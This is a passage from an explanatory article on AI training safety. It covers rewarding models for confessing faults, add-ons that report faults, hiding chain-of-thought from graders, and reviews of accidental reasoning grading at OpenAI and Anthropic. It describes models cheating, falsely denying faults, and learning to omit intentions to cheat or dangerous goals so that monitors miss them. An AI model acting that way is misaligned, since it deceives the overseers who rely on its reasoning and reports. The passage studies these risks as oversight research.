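If admitting a fault lowers the answer's reward even slightly, the scheme can fail where it matters most, when false denials are hard to catch. In the programming example, admitting the fault would still earn more total reward than denying it as long as the admission lowered the answer's reward by less than 0.45 points. If a false denial passes 90% of the time, that limit falls to 0.05 points.

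If the confession's reward affected the answer, the steering problem from the previous section would return, because the confession is in effect a second question. Training could then favour a crude answer with one obvious fault over a careful one with many judgement calls, because judgement calls are harder to report accurately. OpenAI avoids this by applying the confession's reward only to the confession.

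The same network writes the answer and the confession, so training it to confess more honestly can also change its answers. This could be welcome if the answers become more honest too, or harmful if the model becomes less capable. *Split Personality Training* proposes training a small add-on to the network to report faults honestly. The developer switches the add-on off while the model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answers. The add-on's reports still need a grader, so faults that the grader can't detect remain a problem.

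People can also link the two rewards again without changing the training program. If a company compared several versions of a model and released the one that confessed to the fewest faults, it would favour both versions that behave well and versions that confess less, and the count alone wouldn't distinguish them.

### Hiding the model's reasoning from its graders

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and this *chain of thought* can also reveal faults. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that doesn't. If a grader reads the reasoning and lowers the reward for such a sentence, the model may learn to drop the sentence and keep cheating. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders,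 according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. As with confessions, admitting a fault then doesn't lower the model's reward. But unlike a confession, which is rewarded for honesty, the reasoning earns no reward of its own, and it is informative only as long as writing things down helps with the task.

Barak and colleagues consider confessions and monitoring the model's reasoning complementary. Confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning. Other tests measured how well a monitor could detect influences on an answer, such as a hint. Monitors that read confessions often did worse than those that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Those tests weren't designed around wrongdoing, which is what confessions report.

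Developers have also found it hard to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case where OpenAI accidentally let graders see it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no sign that its models had become harder to monitor. Redwood mostly agreed, estimating that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying them.

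The remaining concern is that training could have removed rare statements without changing OpenAI's measurements. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader had penalised only those mentions, the model could have learned to stop mentioning it. The review put the chance that the models had learned to leave out something of this kind at perhaps 3%. It also warned that training on answers alone can change how a model reasons in writing, and that later models can inherit this change when they learn from the outputs of earlier ones. Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore removes the direct pressure on it, but training on the answers can still change it indirectly.
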